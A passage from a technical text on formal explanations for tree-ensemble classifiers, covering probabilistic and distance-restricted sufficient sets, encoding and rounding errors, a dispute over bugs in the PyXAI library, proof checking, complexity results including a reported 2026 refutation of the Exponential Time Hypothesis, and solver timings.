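Constraints can also weaken a fairness check. Yu and colleagues' example includes the rules that a married man is a husband and a married woman is a wife. Under these rules, two married people who differ in sex must also differ in relationship. A two-copy query that varies only sex would therefore exclude all married people, and a model that favoured husbands over wives could pass. To catch this, the query has to let relationship vary along with sex.

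The most extreme constraint allows only the inputs in a data set. Checks are then fast and don't require access to the model's internals, but the explanations may contradict each other on inputs outside the data set. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. If the data set has no platypus, "it feeds its young milk" can explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" can explain why an eagle isn't. A platypus does both, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong about it.

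### Allowing a share of exceptions

A single counterexample defeats a claim of sufficiency, even if millions of other inputs agree with it. A probabilistic sufficient set allows some exceptions. For a chosen threshold *T*, the set *X* passes if

$$\Pr\big(\text{class}(x)=j\;\big|\;x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in X\big)\ge T$$

With *T* = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency if every allowed input has a positive probability. The simplest version gives all inputs equal weight, so the probability is the fraction of matching inputs that get the same prediction. Narodytska and colleagues used the same fraction to assess Anchor's rules, but here it is used to choose which features to keep.

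Allowing exceptions removes a property that the deletion algorithm relies on. In an ordinary check, fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In a probabilistic check it can, as the patient who weighs 70 shows:

| Fixed features | Matching cases | Cases predicted Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Chest pain, weight | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Chest pain, circulation | 4 | 3 | 75% |
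| Chest pain, blocked arteries | 4 | 4 | 100% |

With a threshold of 60%, chest pain alone passes, but chest pain and weight together fail. Limiting the weight to 75 or less excludes the heavier patients, who get Yes more often, so the average falls.

The deletion algorithm can therefore no longer prove that a set is minimal. For example, it might start with all four features fixed and a 60% threshold, and try freeing blocked arteries first. The share falls to 50%, so it keeps that feature, then frees circulation, keeps chest pain and frees weight. It ends with blocked arteries and chest pain, although chest pain alone would meet the threshold. Repeating the pass until it frees nothing more ensures that no single feature can be removed, but it might be possible to remove two at once. A full proof may require testing every subset. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*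 that finding a minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard even for one decision tree, although finding an ordinary minimal set for a tree takes only polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that the property holds again if we average over all instances instead of explaining one. This average measures how often a random input gets the same prediction as a random instance that it matches on the fixed features. In the heart disease forest, it is 76.6% when we fix chest pain and 78.1% when we also fix weight. Knowing the weight makes the prediction less certain for lighter patients, but this loss is smaller than the gain for heavier ones.

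*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) adapts the forest encoding to compute probabilistic sets for one instance. Its formula requires the original class to win, whereas the basic query requires it to lose. A model counter counts the satisfying assignments for a given set of fixed features, and dividing that count by the number of matching inputs gives the share that keep the original class. For the heart disease forest, we replace the three clauses that require two votes for No with (Y₁ ∨ Y₂), (Y₁ ∨ Y₃) and (Y₂ ∨ Y₃). With poor circulation and chest pain fixed, three of the four matching inputs satisfy the formula.

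A model counter must count each input only once. The shortened comparator clauses from the vote-counting circuit are enough for a yes-or-no query, but they can leave some outputs free to be true or false. The model counter would then count the same input several times, unless it uses the full comparator definitions or counts only distinct assignments to the feature variables.

Exact counting is impractical for large formulas, so the method uses ApproxMC, an approximate counter. The search starts from an ordinary minimal sufficient set and frees features one at a time while the share stays at or above the threshold.

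For the forests in their experiments, Izza and colleagues replaced the counter with random sampling, which was faster and gave similar results at thresholds up to 97%. About 18,400 samples are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Some of the average sizes at a threshold of 95% were:

| Data set | Features | Guaranteed set | 95% set |
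|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| Soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| German Credit | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The feature sets became shorter on all 17 data sets, and on average at least 96% of the inputs that matched a shortened set got the same prediction. They barely shrank on the parity data, because the correct class depends on whether a count is odd or even, so one unknown feature can make both classes equally likely. For neural networks that classify images of digits, the approximate counter reduced the sets from between 19 and 30 pixels to between 9 and 13 at a threshold of 99%.

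A short set can also mean that the forest gives nearly every input the same class. If 95% of all inputs get the instance's prediction, the empty set passes even though it fixes no features.

The percentages are shares of possible combinations of feature values, which may be very different from shares of real cases. The model predicts Yes for 75% of the combinations with poor circulation and chest pain. The exceptions are patients with clear arteries who weigh 75 or less. If 90% of a hospital's patients have clear arteries, half weigh 75 or less, and the features are independent, the exceptions make up 45% of cases and the share of Yes predictions falls to 55%. Weighting the combinations by real data gives a more useful figure, but its accuracy depends on how well the data represent future cases.

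### Staying close to the instance

Another way to relax the check is to consider only inputs near the instance. A set of features is sufficient within distance ε if every input that matches the instance on those features and lies within ε of it gets the same prediction as the instance. The query needs one more condition, *d(x, v)* ≤ ε, where *d* is the distance between the input *x* and the instance *v*.

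If the distance is the number of changed features, the condition is the cardinality constraint from the robustness query. If the condition instead limits how far each numerical feature can move, the encoder forbids every interval wholly outside that limit. For example, if weight can change by at most 5, a patient who weighs 70 stays in the interval up to 75, while one who weighs 74 can also reach the interval above it.

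Fixing an extra feature still only removes inputs, so the deletion algorithm still works. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the duality between sufficient and flipping sets also holds. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that any tool for finding adversarial examples (nearby inputs with a different prediction) can answer the queries, provided it returns only real examples and always finds one if one exists. This matters most for neural networks, for which Marques-Silva reports no visible progress on unrestricted explanations since 2019. Researchers have turned to distance-restricted explanations instead.

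The distance limit doesn't rule out impossible inputs, since changing one entry can produce an unmarried husband. It also guarantees nothing about inputs just beyond it.

For the heart disease patient who weighs 80, three of these checks return the same set, but it answers a different question each time.

| Check | Minimal set | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Blocked arteries and chest pain, or circulation, chest pain and weight | Can any input the encoding allows change the prediction? |
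| With the rule "chest pain implies blocked arteries" | Chest pain | Can any input that obeys the rule change it? |
| Threshold of 60% | Chest pain | Do at least 60% of matching inputs get the same prediction? |
| At most one changed feature | Chest pain | Can changing any one of the other features change it? |

A patient who also weighs 80 and has chest pain, but has clear arteries and good circulation, gets No. The rule excludes this patient, the threshold allows the exception, and the distance limit leaves the patient out because two features differ. An explanation that lists only "chest pain" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the rule, threshold or distance limit it depends on.

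## Errors in the encoding, the solver and the definitions

Users can test a counterexample by running it through the classifier. If the prediction does not change, the encoding or the solver is wrong. They cannot test an unsatisfiable result this way, so they can trust it only if the clauses correctly describe the classifier, the solver made no mistake and the surrounding code set up the intended query.

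### Formulas that are too loose or too strict

A formula that is too loose allows votes the classifier can never produce, which leads to false counterexamples. The heart disease formula has this fault without its at-most-one clauses, and running the forest on the patient the solver returns reveals the error. A formula that is too strict excludes real inputs and leads to false proofs, which this test can't catch because the solver returns no input to run.

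Suppose an encoder mistakenly requires three votes for No from the heart disease forest instead of two. With poor circulation and chest pain fixed, Tree 3 must vote Yes, so three votes for No are impossible and the solver correctly reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This result wrongly implies that the two features are sufficient, as the earlier counterexample (0, 0, 1, 70) shows.

The deletion algorithm relies on both counterexamples and proofs. If it accepts a false counterexample, it keeps a feature it could have freed, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. A false proof makes it free one that should have stayed fixed, and the final set is no longer guaranteed to be sufficient. A program can catch false counterexamples by running the classifier on each one before accepting it.

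A single misplaced value can also cause a false proof. Tree 2 tests whether weight is above 75, so a patient who weighs exactly 75 belongs in the lower interval. If the encoder implements the test as "75 or more", it puts this patient in the upper interval. The solver would then wrongly prove that poor circulation, chest pain and weight guarantee Yes for the patient (1, 0, 1, 75), although the forest predicts No for (0, 0, 1, 75). Values on a threshold are not unusual when a feature takes whole numbers.

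### Differences from the deployed software

An encoding can follow a published definition exactly and still describe a different classifier from the one in use. For example, a formula that counts votes is wrong for a scikit-learn forest, which averages its trees' probabilities.

With two classes, XGBoost converts its intercept, or base score, from a probability to log-odds and then adds the trees' scores. If the base score is 0.2, the sum starts at about −1.39. If the trees add 1 for some input, the total is −0.39, a probability of about 40%, and the model predicts the negative class. An encoding that omits the base score gives the same input a total of 1 and predicts the positive class.

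A correct translation can become wrong after a software update. Recent XGBoost versions changed how they store the base score, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* report that the PyXAI library gave incorrect predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3 until PyXAI 2.0.0 fixed the problem. The same release corrected PyXAI's handling of discrete feature values in LightGBM, another boosted-tree library.

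A proof covers records with missing values only if the encoding includes "missing" as a separate possibility. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the library learns during training which branch a missing value should take. It may send a missing age down the "5 or under" branch at one node and the "over 30" branch at another, a combination that the ordering clauses forbid. XGBoost's trees also treat the empty entries of a sparse table as missing, so zeros that a file leaves out can be read as missing values.

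### Rounded inputs

Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, with 32 or 64 bits. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* describes how scikit-learn rounds each feature value to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold. ONNX, a common format for trained models, instead compares two numbers of the same type.

scikit-learn rounds feature values to 32 bits but compares them with 64-bit thresholds, so it can take a different branch from an exact comparison. If a value and a threshold are both 0.1, an exact comparison takes the branch for values at or below the threshold. scikit-learn rounds the value to about 0.1000000015, which is above the threshold, and takes the other branch. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) describes how a converter's developer found this mixed comparison only after other ideas had failed and they had gone back to scikit-learn's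 code. tidypredict is an R package that translates models for use in databases. *Float precision at split boundaries*, in its documentation, warns of similar mismatches, because XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use 32-bit thresholds while R and most databases use more precise numbers.

Data preparation can also send an input down another path, because a very slight change in a value is enough. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a conversion that replaces division by *y* with multiplication by 1/*y*, which can cause such a change.

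The interval encoding remains valid under this kind of rounding, because rounding can make two values equal but cannot reverse their order. The test results therefore still satisfy the ordering clauses, and a proof that leaves a numerical feature free still covers all its values. When a feature is fixed, however, the encoder may choose the wrong interval, as it did for the patient who weighs 75. To avoid this, the encoder should process and round the value exactly as the deployed software does before choosing the interval.

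### Rounded scores

Vote counts are whole numbers, so rounding cannot affect them. Boosted trees add decimal scores, which a real program may round, so its result can differ from that of an exact proof. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual logical encoding of boosted trees, which uses exact real arithmetic. Suppose one class gets 0.1 and 0.2 from its two trees and another gets 0.3 and 0. The classes tie in exact arithmetic and in 32-bit arithmetic, but the first class wins in 64-bit arithmetic because 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004.

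The order of addition matters too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic equals 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. They prove that a method can be correct about a model in exact arithmetic and wrong about the program that runs it. A more precise solver does not help, because the program still rounds. Their proofs concern neural networks but need only sums of constants, and a boosted-tree score is such a sum.

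XGBoost's documentation lists the order of addition among the reasons why results can differ slightly between runs. The order can also change between versions. Capital One's *Pitfalls of Incorrectly Tuned XGBoost Hyperparameters* reports that XGBoost 1.3.0 began adding the base score at the start of the sum. The two methods are mathematically equivalent and, according to the article, should give no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, but it includes an example where predictions changed noticeably.

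A safety margin solves the rounding problem for most queries. Suppose each class has 100 trees, and each tree adds or subtracts at most 0.5. By the standard error bound for 32-bit sums, rounding can change a class's total by at most about 0.0003, whatever the order of addition. If the solver proves that every rival is always more than 0.0006 behind the predicted class, rounding cannot change the winner. The MaxSAT check then compares the rival's greatest lead with −0.0006 instead of zero. The Setosa flower with only its petal length fixed passes this check, because its closest rival is always at least 0.08159 behind.

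### The bugs in PyXAI

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) describe their library, PyXAI, as faithful, meaning that its explanations reflect the exact behaviour of the model, unlike those of LIME, Anchor and SHAP. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested PyXAI's explanations in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (November 2025). They checked whether each set of features was sufficient and, if so, minimal, and ran similar checks on flipping sets. They reported incorrect explanations on most of the data sets.

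The PyXAI developers' reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, concedes one bug in the library. PyXAI's *Random Forest Explanations* states that a forest predicts class 1 only if more than half of its trees vote for it, so a tie goes to class 0. The code implemented this rule incorrectly, which made some explanations wrong.

For example, suppose Trees 1 and 2 of the heart disease forest form a forest of their own, with Yes as class 1. Both vote Yes for the patient (1, 0, 1, 80). If blocked arteries and chest pain are fixed at their values for this patient, Tree 1 always votes Yes, but Tree 2 votes No when the weight falls to 70. The vote is then tied, so the correct prediction is No. A program that gave ties to Yes would wrongly accept the two features as sufficient.

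The developers fixed the bug and added the critics' examples to the code repository. They say such errors do not seem frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. That is plausible, because a program with the wrong tie rule accepts an insufficient set only if every counterexample to that set is a tie. Still, the guarantee for each of these explanations was false.

### A patient aged 25

The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies, especially the failures of minimality, to a difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues explain a prediction by the instance's feature values, while PyXAI uses the conditions that the trees test and a theory of how those conditions are related.

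The reply illustrates this with a forest that uses two features, age and whether a patient has had a certain vaccine, to decide whether the patient can receive a medication. The prediction is positive if

(age > 5 and age ≤ 30) or (age > 5 and not vaccinated).

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so the prediction is positive. The two definitions give these answers:

| Question | Feature values | Conditions in the trees |
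|---|---|---|
| What guarantees the prediction? | Age | Over 5 and not over 30; or over 5 and unvaccinated |
| What can change it? | Age | Becoming 5 or under; or becoming over 30 and vaccinated |

For the feature-value answer, the age is fixed at 25, so the first half of the rule holds whatever the vaccination status, and age alone is sufficient. Vaccination status is not sufficient on its own, because an unvaccinated three-year-old gets a negative prediction. Age is therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and an explanation that also uses vaccination contains an unnecessary feature.

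The other answer starts from the conditions that are true of the patient: over 5, not over 30 and unvaccinated. "Over 5 and unvaccinated" guarantees a positive prediction. Without "unvaccinated", a vaccinated 40-year-old is a counterexample, and without "over 5", the unvaccinated three-year-old is. Neither condition can be removed, so the explanation is minimal. Counting features instead of conditions makes it look redundant.

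The same reasoning explains the second row. Changing the age alone can flip the prediction, so age is a minimal flipping set. PyXAI's developers object that this does not tell the patient what to change, since being 26 makes no difference. They offer two specific changes instead, but a 25-year-old can only make the one that requires being over 30 and vaccinated. They describe this as waiting five years, which is slightly too short because the patient would then be exactly 30, not over 30.

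The feature-value definition is common in the field. Marques-Silva uses it while noting that conditions can take forms other than "equals", and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation by features that may take arbitrary values. But conditions can show problems that feature values hide. A doctor may see nothing wrong with "the patient is 25", but the condition "over 5" shows that the model would also approve the medication for a six-year-old. A tool based on feature values could show part of this by printing the interval its proof covers, from 5 to 30.

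The explanation with two features can even be more general. If ages run from 0 to 100 and all combinations are equally likely, "over 5 and not over 30" covers 25% of the feature space and "over 5 and unvaccinated" covers 47.5%. The reply points out that several of the critics had argued for general explanations in earlier work.

Differences in definition do not explain all the remaining errors. Huang and colleagues gave one example for random forests and one for boosted trees in which PyXAI returned a set of conditions that could not change the prediction. The developers reply that PyXAI returns neither set when it uses the domain theory, "as it should be". Without a theory, a program can make "over 30" true and leave "over 5" false, which no age satisfies. Audemard and colleagues describe the theory as an option, and the sample program in their paper requests a contrastive explanation without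 specifying a theory. The order of two thresholds follows from arithmetic, so a safer design would always include it and make only the knowledge about the data optional.

The disputed minimality failures are much less serious than the tie bug, which produced explanations that did not guarantee the prediction. An explanation that is sufficient but not minimal still guarantees the prediction.

### Proofs that a program can check

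Many SAT solvers can write a proof of an unsatisfiable answer for a separate program to check, so users do not have to trust the solver. The proof lists the clauses the solver learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which has no members and so can never be true. To check a clause, the program assumes that all its members are false and propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

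The proof that the heart disease forest never predicts Yes without chest pain needs only two steps. The formula requires two votes for Yes and sets c (chest pain) to false.

1. The first learned clause is (Y₁ ∨ c). Assume that Y₁ and c are both false. Trees 2 and 3 must then vote Yes. Tree 2 can do so only if circulation is poor, but with poor circulation and no chest pain Tree 3 votes No. This is a contradiction, so the clause is valid.
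2. The second is the empty clause, so there is nothing to assume. Since c is false, the learned clause makes Y₁ true. But Tree 1 votes No without chest pain, whether the arteries are blocked or clear. This contradiction completes the proof.

The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than a solver, and researchers have proved some checkers correct. Proofs from MaxSAT solvers must also record changes to the weights, and proofs from SMT solvers must also record the arithmetic, so that the checker can verify those steps.

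Checking a proof does not show whether the clauses match the classifier. The checker would accept the earlier proof from the formula with three votes for No, because that formula is unsatisfiable. It also cannot detect that a program fixed the wrong feature or used a definition the user did not expect.

### Explainers with a correctness proof

Another approach is to prove the explanation program itself correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) does this with Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and then extracts a working program from the proofs. The program's explanations are guaranteed to be correct, but it handles only monotonic classifiers and a somewhat larger family called stable classifiers.

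In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Checking a set of features takes only two predictions, one with every feature outside the set at its lowest value and one with each at its highest. If both give the instance's class, so does every input in between. The heart disease forest is monotonic if we replace good circulation with poor circulation, but ordinary training does not ensure monotonicity. A similar program for tree ensembles in general would also need a proof that its encoder is correct, and either a verified solver or a proof checker.

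Progress in this direction has been slow. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) left certified tools for other kinds of query to future research. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, extended certification to listing explanations, but again focused on monotonic classifiers.

### Comparing tools

Running two independent tools on the same model can reveal errors in either. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (Törnblom, 2020) compared Silva and VoTE, which check whether small changes to an input can alter a tree ensemble's prediction. Instead of SAT, both use abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once. The tools gave different robustness results for some ensembles, and the comparison uncovered bugs in both.

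A comparison of two verification tools is fair only if both analyse the same model. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) converted Silva's models into VoTE's format, converted them back and checked that nothing had changed. While setting this up, they noticed that Silva stores whole numbers in the leaves and normalises them during analysis, whereas VoTE stores decimals. They added the same normalisation to VoTE and then found no discrepancies in the conversions. On models for recognising handwritten digits, the two tools reported the same number of robust images whenever they solved the same number of images within the time limit.

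Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. If a forest averages probabilities, two programs that count votes instead will agree with each other, and both can be wrong. Round-trip conversion has a similar weakness, because a converter that misreads "<" as "≤" in one direction can undo the mistake in the other.

The same idea can test a SAT encoding. Each leaf produces one clause, so a program can turn the path clauses back into trees and compare them with the stored model, leaf by leaf. This checks the whole structure of the trees, but not how the software evaluates them. To test the evaluation, a user can fix every feature to its value in some input and check that the formula allows the class the classifier predicts and no other. For the heart disease forest, 16 such tests cover every case. A larger forest has too many cases to test all of them, so the tests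 should concentrate on values at thresholds, tied votes, nearly equal scores and missing entries.

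## How much the queries cost

A query about a tree ensemble can take a few milliseconds or too long to be practical. Complexity theory describes the worst cases, and experiments show how long queries take on trained models.

### Worst cases

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does a counterexample exist?" is in NP because the counterexample itself is the evidence. "Are these features sufficient?" is the opposite question, so it is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. No known kind of evidence for sufficiency is always short, and a solver's proof can be exponentially longer than the formula.

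To check that a set of features is a minimal sufficient set, we must check that it is sufficient, which is a coNP question, and that freeing any one of its features allows a counterexample, which is an NP question. Problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question form the class Dᵖ. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that for random forests this check is Dᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

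| Question about a forest | Class |
|---|---|
| Can an input with these fixed features get a different prediction? | NP |
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | coNP |
| Are they a minimal sufficient set? | Dᵖ |
| Is this feature in any minimal sufficient set? | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | Σ₂ᵖ |
| How many matching inputs keep the prediction? | #P |

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "there is a set such that for every input...", and #P contains counting problems. Theorists believe both are harder than NP. But if P equalled NP, every problem in the table except counting would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

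### Turning a formula into a forest

The proof of Dᵖ-completeness converts logical formulas into forests. It starts from an "or" of several terms, each of which is an "and" of variables or their negations. For example, (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬g ∧ c ∧ w) has two terms. Given a formula with *n* terms, the construction has two steps:

1. For each term, build a tree that votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. The tree needs only one test per variable in the term.
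2. Add *n* − 1 trees that consist of a single leaf and always vote 1.

The forest has 2*n* − 1 trees, so a class needs *n* votes to win. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least one vote from the term trees and *n* − 1 from the constant trees, so it wins. If no term is true, it gets only *n* − 1 votes and loses. The forest therefore predicts 1 exactly when the formula is true.

For the two-term example, the construction gives one tree for each term and one constant tree. If the letters stand for the same features as before, these three trees make the same prediction as the heart disease forest for each of the 16 patients.

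A minimal sufficient set for a prediction of 1 corresponds to a prime implicant of the formula, which is an "and" of conditions that guarantees the formula is true but no longer does if any condition is removed. Theorists already knew that recognising prime implicants is Dᵖ-complete. A fast method for recognising minimal sufficient sets in every forest would also give a fast method for recognising prime implicants.

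Limiting the depth of the trees does not make these queries much easier. In 3-SAT, each clause of a formula has at most three variables. The formula's negation is therefore an "or" of terms with at most three variables each, which the construction turns into a forest of depth 3. This forest always predicts 1 exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable, so checking whether it does also solves the 3-SAT problem.

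The forests in the proof are unlike trained ones, since almost half their trees ignore the input. The result rules out a polynomial-time method that works on every forest, unless P equals NP, but a solver can still be fast on the forests people train.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with computer-checked proofs that their AI models had found.

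Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

for any fixed limit on clause length. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

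3-SAT therefore does not need fully exponential time, but these running times are still far from polynomial. P versus NP remains open, and the completeness results for forests still hold because their proofs don't use ETH.

The refutation of ETH removes one argument that checking sufficiency is slow. The construction above turns a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into a forest with *n* features, so if ETH were true, any algorithm for checking sufficiency would need exponential time in the number of features on some forests.

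A slightly weaker version of the argument still works. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990 instead, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict the hypothesis. If it is true, checking sufficiency still takes close to exponential time for some forests.

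The new subexponential 3-SAT algorithms don't help practical solvers with problems of the size those solvers handle. For a million variables, the exponent *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) is about 0.97*n* with base-2 logarithms, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would barely improve on trying every assignment. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

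The Turkish technology site Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long doubted the exponential time hypothesis, described the finding as "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He added that it opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

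Conflict-driven solvers derive learned clauses by resolution, which combines clauses such as (p ∨ x) and (q ∨ ¬x) into (p ∨ q). They can therefore prove a forest's formula unsatisfiable quickly only if it has a short resolution proof. Some formulas have no short proof. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for typical random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long. Their theorem holds whether or not the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true.

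### Timings for majority-vote forests

In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva timed the search for one minimal sufficient set on 32 data sets, using a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. Each forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth between 3 and 8, and accuracies ranged from 76% to 100%. They tried forests of 30 to 200 trees and chose 100 because that size gave the best accuracy.

The average time per instance was under a second on all but three data sets: 64-feature digits, letters and spoken vowels. Those three appear here with five others.

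| Data set | Features | Classes | Nodes in forest | Clauses | Solver, average seconds | Anchor, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 64 features | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 28.15 |
| Letters | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 68,148 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Spoken vowels | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 88,696 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Digits, 16 features | 16 | 10 | 12,004 | 59,922 | 0.94 | 3.68 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 10 | 2 | 9,840 | 66,776 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
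| Speech sounds | 5 | 2 | 8,962 | 49,840 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 1,446 | 25,603 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Artificial counting task | 10 | 2 | 8,776 | 8,646 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The solver was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor's average time was about 14 times as long. This compares only speed, since Anchor's rules don't guarantee the prediction. Anchor did best against the solver on datasets with many classes, and was faster on 30% of the letter instances and 34% of the vowel instances.

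Some explanations took much longer than average. The slowest took 14.64 seconds on the 64-feature digits data and 2.13 seconds on the telescope data, about 15 times the telescope average.

If a query in the deletion algorithm times out, the program can keep the feature being tested fixed and continue. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, although it may not be minimal. But if the user asked only whether a particular set of features is sufficient, a timeout leaves the question unanswered.

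These timings do not cover very large forests. The largest in the table, the letter forest, has about 22,000 leaves, while 100 trees grown without a depth limit can have millions.

### What makes a query slow

The forests for speech sounds and the artificial task both have two classes and nearly the same number of leaves. The speech formula has almost six times as many clauses because its features are numerical and each threshold adds clauses, while the artificial task has only yes-or-no features. The artificial task has only ten features, so a program could check all 1,024 possible inputs directly.

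The iris forest is much smaller than the one for the artificial task, but its formula has three times as many clauses. Most of those clauses are for counting votes, which takes far fewer clauses when there are only two classes.

More classes can also make the search harder. The letter and telescope formulas are about the same size, but a letter explanation took more than 11 times as long. Letter has 16 features to test and telescope has ten, but that explains only part of the difference. With two classes, a rival needs about half of the 100 votes, so the solver can rule it out once enough trees have voted against it. With 26 classes, the solver has 25 rivals to rule out, and a class can win with as few as four votes if the others are evenly split.

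More trees and deeper trees make the formula larger, but the 2021 results don't isolate these effects because each forest comes from a different data set. Formula size alone also doesn't predict query time well, as the telescope and letter forests show.

Explaining a 64-feature digit takes up to 64 queries. The average time per feature is about 0.04 seconds for the digits and 0.10 seconds for the letters, so each query is quicker for the digits, but a full explanation takes longer because it needs more queries.

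A search for relevant features can take far more queries than a fairness check, which needs just one. In the earlier relevance experiments on chess endgames, proving a feature irrelevant required checking thousands of candidate sets, but each check took less than 2 milliseconds.

Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT encoding for their forests. It performed about as well as earlier SMT methods for boosted trees, and switching to an encoding that used only clauses made the solver much faster. Weighted scores make this switch harder, and the MaxSAT method needs a separate maximisation for each rival class. Without shortcuts, explaining one prediction of a vowel classifier with 13 features and 11 classes could take up to 130 maximisation problems.

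Izza and colleagues report that SAT and MaxSAT methods frequently outperformed SMT in their 2026 experiments, even though the SAT and MaxSAT formulas can be much larger, as in the boosted-tree vowel model described earlier. SAT-based search can make up for a longer formula if propagation rules out more possibilities at each step.

### Checking the trees separately

Checking each tree separately can prove sufficiency with less computation. With certain features fixed, a program checks whether every leaf that an input can still reach votes for the predicted class. If this is true of more than half the trees, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. A minimal set that passes this test is called a majoritary reason, and the PyXAI library can compute one.

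Each check requires only a pass through the trees, so the deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time. For the heart disease patient who weighs 70, it finds the same set as the solver. With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, Trees 1 and 3 vote Yes whatever the circulation and weight.

In other forests, the test can demand too many features. Take a forest with three trees and two yes-or-no features, x and y:

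- Tree 1 votes Yes if x is 1.
- Tree 2 votes Yes if x is 0.
- Tree 3 votes Yes if y is 1.

For the instance (1, 1), fixing y is sufficient because Tree 3 votes Yes and exactly one of the other two trees also votes Yes, whatever the value of x. But the test fails when x is free, because only Tree 3's vote is certain. It passes only when x is fixed as well. The resulting set guarantees the prediction but includes an unnecessary feature, because the test ignores the fact that x cannot be both 0 and 1.

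Majoritary reasons are useful when a user needs a quick guarantee and can accept some extra features. They can't prove that a feature is irrelevant, and a set of features that fails the quick test may still be sufficient. A program can run the quick test first and the solver only if the test fails.

Even finding a smallest majoritary reason is easier than finding a smallest sufficient set. A candidate can be checked leaf by leaf, so the search can be written as one MaxSAT problem, without a loop that looks for counterexamples.

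### Compiling the forest

Another approach is to convert the whole forest into a form that makes later queries easy, such as a logical circuit or decision diagram with the right structure. The heart disease forest reduces to a single decision tree with four tests:

1. If there is no chest pain, predict No.
2. Otherwise, if the arteries are blocked, predict Yes.
3. Otherwise, if circulation is good, predict No.
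4. Otherwise, predict Yes if the weight is above 75 and No if it is not.

The original three trees have seven tests in total and require a vote count. With the compiled tree, a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient by following the branches that the fixed values allow. If blocked arteries and chest pain are fixed, only the Yes leaf in the second step remains, so the two features are sufficient.

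The compiled model can be exponentially larger than the forest, because combining trees can multiply the number of cases. In the XCount experiments, building one decision diagram for the whole ensemble was the least successful method. Compilation is therefore best suited to small models that users will query many times, since the work of compiling is done only once.

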